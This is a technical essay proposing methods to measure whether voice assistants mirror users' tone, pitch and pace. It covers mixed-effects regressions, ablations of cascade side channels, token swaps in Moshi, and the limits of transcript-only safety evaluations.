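Echo is a particular risk when an assistant talks through a loudspeaker, because the microphone picks up its voice along with the user's. The "user" recording then sounds more like the assistant than the user did. A full-duplex model may also respond to its own voice as if it were the user's. *What Did I Just Say?* (2026) describes a model that deliberately receives its own speech through the speech input, so that it can track how much of its answer the user heard before interrupting. Anyone testing such a model would have to log this feedback separately from the user's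 audio.

### Measuring change over a conversation

Some mirroring may take several turns to develop, so a test with one reply per conversation could miss it. Levitan found that speakers' average speaking rates were closer to their partner's than to a stranger's, although they did not match each other's rate from turn to turn. As in the tourist dialogues, a tester can look for proximity and convergence, which depend on the gap $|r - x|$ between the assistant's voice and the user's, or for synchrony, which is measured by correlating each of the assistant's turns with the user's turn before it. A negative correlation means the assistant's voice moves in the opposite direction to the user's.

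The gap between the user's speech and the assistant's can be a misleading measure of mirroring, because it can shrink when only the user changes. Suppose an assistant always speaks at 4.35 syllables per second and the user slows down from 6.0 to 4.5. The gap shrinks from 1.65 to 0.15, which looks like convergence by the assistant.

Mehlman and colleagues found the reverse when they recorded groups of adults and families talking to an animated alien, whose lines a hidden operator selected. The children's loudness moved away from the alien's over the session. The alien's loudness stayed the same while the children got louder, probably because they were growing more confident.

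To allow for people whose voices were alike to begin with, Mehlman and colleagues used a mixed-effects model, a regression that gives each pair of speakers its own baseline. For utterance *i* by speaker *a* and utterance *j* by speaker *b* in session *s*, the model is:

$$\Delta_{s,i,j} = \beta_{s,a,b} + \gamma\, I(i,j) + \varepsilon$$

Δ is the difference between the two utterances in some feature, and $\beta_{s,a,b}$ is the usual difference between the two speakers. *I* is 1 if the utterances come from the same turn and 0 otherwise. In this study, a turn was one question from the alien and everyone's answers. A negative *γ* means that people sounded more alike within a turn than across turns. For the adults' average pitch, *γ* was −25.8, apparently in hertz. To look for change over time, the team set *I* to 1 for the last five turns and 0 for the first five. They also applied a Bonferroni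 correction, which makes the significance threshold stricter as the number of tests grows.

The adults adapted to each other within turns, but neither they nor the families adapted to the alien in this way. These results concern how people respond to an agent. A version for testing the agent's own voice could use the mirroring slope instead of a gap:

$$r = \alpha + u_{\text{speaker}} + v_{\text{sentence}} + (\beta + \delta t)\,x + \varepsilon$$

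In this proposal, *u* and *v* give each speaker and each sentence a separate baseline, *t* is the turn number, and *δ* is positive if mirroring grows during the conversation. The input would be a series of recorded turns that make sense whatever the assistant answers. Even good scripts sometimes fail. Wu and colleagues had to drop 14 of 162 scripted sessions that drifted off topic or ended early. Changes of topic also need attention because, in Levitan's recordings, partners became more alike in pace during a game and then reverted when the next game began.

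The regression should also let the slope *β* differ between speakers, because many replies to one voice are evidence about only that voice. Levitan had a similar problem when she pooled nearly 4,500 exchanges. Speakers clearly matched each other's average loudness from turn to turn overall (t = −7.56), but only four of her twelve sessions showed the effect when analyzed separately.

### Testing a cascade

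A cascade is the easiest design to test, because developers can read what passes between its components. The following steps are a proposal:

1. Run the fixed-words test with everything switched on. Save each transcript, side-channel message, reply text and voice instruction.
2. Give the language model the same transcript for every version of a sentence, whatever the recogniser wrote. If the slope shrinks, differences between the transcripts were causing some of it.
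3. Restore the original transcripts and switch off the side channels, or fill them with the values from a neutral recording. If the slope shrinks now, the side channels were responsible.
4. Hold both constant. If a slope remains, the user's voice has a route that the developers overlooked, such as timing markers.

The developers could also combine the transcript of the woman's bright recording with the emotion label from her sad one, and vice versa. If the assistant's voice matches the label in both cases, the label affects the voice more than the transcript does.

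Switching off a side channel may mean removing it from more than one place. The pipeline in *PRISM* (2026) sorts measurements of the user's voice into labels, which a language model turns into a short description. The component that writes the reply receives this description, and another component uses it to check the finished reply, including whether the reply's emotion and intensity align with the user's. Removing the description only from the component that writes the reply would leave this check in place, and the check could encourage mirroring if "align" means having the same emotion.

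Cascades can also be used to check the test itself. A plain cascade that receives identical transcripts should have a slope of zero, so any other result points to a fault in the recordings or the measurements. A developer could then add Levitan's rule for matching the user's speaking rate, weakened to a slope of 0.10. If the test doesn't measure a slope close to that, it isn't sensitive enough to rule out mirroring of that size in other assistants.

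### Testing a closed model

Outsiders can control only the input to a model like GPT-Live and measure only its output. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), developers receive a transcript of the user's speech and the text of the model's replies. A tester can use the transcript to confirm that the words came through, but it doesn't show that the model bases its answer on it. OpenAI describes GPT-Live-1 as reasoning over incoming and outgoing audio together.

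A tester could instead compare the original recording with a flat re-synthesis of its transcript. If the woman's bright recording gets a livelier answer than a monotone version of the same words, something in the sound made the difference. That could be her tone, but it could also be her timbre or the artificial quality of the synthetic speech. A better design would therefore use three inputs:

- the woman's original recording
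- a synthetic copy of her voice that keeps her original timing and pitch
- a synthetic copy of her voice that speaks in a flat tone.

The difference between the replies to the two synthetic copies measures the effect of her tone. The difference between the replies to the original and the expressive copy measures how much the synthesis changed the model's behaviour.

If the model also accepts typed input, a fourth condition can help explain a slope of zero. *Represented but Ignored* compares a bare transcript with one that includes a cue such as "(with sadness)". If an assistant answers in the same voice even when the text states the user's mood, a slope of zero with audio doesn't prove that it failed to detect the tone, because it may not adjust its voice to mood at all. Some assistants barely change their speed when asked to, so a slope near zero for pace would mean little for them.

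With GPT-Live-1, a tester may be able to keep the reply's words nearly constant, because developers choose the text model to which it delegates questions. The tester could replace that model with a program that always returns "That's a big change. Are you helping her pack?" Any change in the voice would then come from the speaking model. GPT-Live-1 may reword the line or answer without delegating, so the tester would have to check the text of each reply, exclude those with different wording, and report how many they excluded. If the woman's bright voice makes rewording more likely, excluding those replies could bias the result.

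OpenAI also lets developers set tone, pace and style in the system prompt. The prompt should stay the same throughout the test and contain no style instructions, since one such as "be lively" could hide the model's response to the user's tone.

### Testing an open model

Open models allow more precise tests, because a researcher can change the model's internal inputs as well as the recording. In Moshi, the most direct way to find out whether the user's tone affects the voice would be to fix the text of the reply and swap only the user's acoustic tokens. This too is a proposal:

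1. Take a recording of the woman and use software to make a second version with higher pitch but the same timing. (Her bright and sad recordings won't work, because they differ in length and the speech sounds wouldn't line up.)
2. Encode both versions with Mimi, then combine the semantic tokens of the first with the acoustic tokens of the second.
3. Run Moshi many times on the original tokens and on the combined ones, supplying the same text tokens for its reply each time.
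4. Compare the pitch of the replies.

Moshi's separate text and audio streams make these changes possible. If the reply's pitch rises after the swap, the user's acoustic tokens must have influenced Moshi's voice by a route other than the reply's words.

Fixing the text stream also fixes most of the reply's pace, because the stream's padding sets when each word starts. To test pace, a researcher would have to fix the order of the words but let Moshi generate the padding between them.

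The acoustic tokens carry some of the user's words as well as her tone, so swapping these tokens can garble what she said. Using two versions of one recording reduces this risk, because both contain the same words at the same moments. The researcher should still decode the combined tokens into sound and check the transcript.

That check needs a baseline, as an experiment by Saloev and colleagues illustrates. They used eight sentences from one speaker and measured a recogniser's word error rate:

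| Version of the recording | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 19.4% |
| Encoded and decoded by Mimi, with no changes | 49.3% |
| One semantic token replaced | 49.3% |
| All semantic tokens replaced by the same token | 70.1% |

Replacing all the semantic tokens seems to add about 51 points of error compared with the original, but Mimi had already added 30 of those points before any tokens were replaced. Huang and colleagues found that Mimi did much less damage to other recordings, so each experiment needs its own baseline.

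The combined tokens may also form a mixture that was absent from Moshi's training data, and that alone could change its voice. As a control, the researcher could swap acoustic tokens between two versions whose pitch differs by a barely audible amount. If this affects the replies as much as a swap between versions with a large pitch difference, the mixing is probably responsible.

Researchers could then look for the parts of the model that produce the mirroring. *Tracing a Sparse Emotion-Control Circuit in LLM-Based Text-to-Speech* (2026) describes a method for synthesisers that uses pairs of outputs with the same text and speaker, one imitating a neutral recording and the other an emotional one. Copying a single internal value from the emotional run into the neutral run shows whether that value makes the speech more emotional. In Moshi, the pair would be a reply to the woman's normal voice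 and a reply to her raised one. Probes can locate information about her pitch inside a model, but this method would show whether that information changes how the model speaks.

In designs with a thinker and a talker, it is natural to make the swap between the two. In Qwen3-Omni, a researcher could keep the thinker's text and replace the audio representations that the talker receives with those from a flat reading. If the assistant's voice becomes flatter, the talker was using the woman's tone directly.

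### What transcript-only evaluations miss

Many evaluations of voice assistants transcribe the replies before scoring them. Two replies with the same words get the same score, even if the assistant whispers one and shouts the other. Such a test can detect a change in wording, but it cannot distinguish a mirroring slope of 0 from a slope of 1.

Most of OpenAI's safety tests of GPT-4o didn't measure its tone of voice. In one comparison, GPT-4o scored 0.93 for avoiding unsafe answers in audio, close to its 0.95 in text. An assistant that shouted its refusals at angry users could have scored just as well, and OpenAI's voice classifier wasn't designed to detect this.

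The newer tests of GPT-Live use real recordings from users who agreed to share them, which should include a wider range of tones. OpenAI says it transcribes the audio, generates the model's response and evaluates that response for safety, but it doesn't specify whether the model receives the recording or the transcript. Using the transcript would remove the users' tone before the model answers. In the emotional reliance category, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 and its predecessor 0.88, a difference that was not statistically significant. A voice that grows softer and sadder along with a lonely user's might encourage such reliance, but OpenAI doesn't report measuring this.

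Other evaluations have the same gap. Wu and colleagues played identical audio to Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic and to a cascade, which is close to a fixed-words test, but they judged the conversations from transcripts and used the sound only to rate speech quality. *EchoChain* (2026), a test of how four closed full-duplex models handle interruptions, lists prosodic adaptation as something it doesn't evaluate.

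OpenAI could close the gap without new prompts. It already generates speech for some of its safety tests, so it could produce each prompt in several tones, keep the audio of the replies, and report a mirroring slope next to the safety score. For emotional reliance, the most useful recordings would be of the same sentence expressing loneliness, spoken at several levels of distress.
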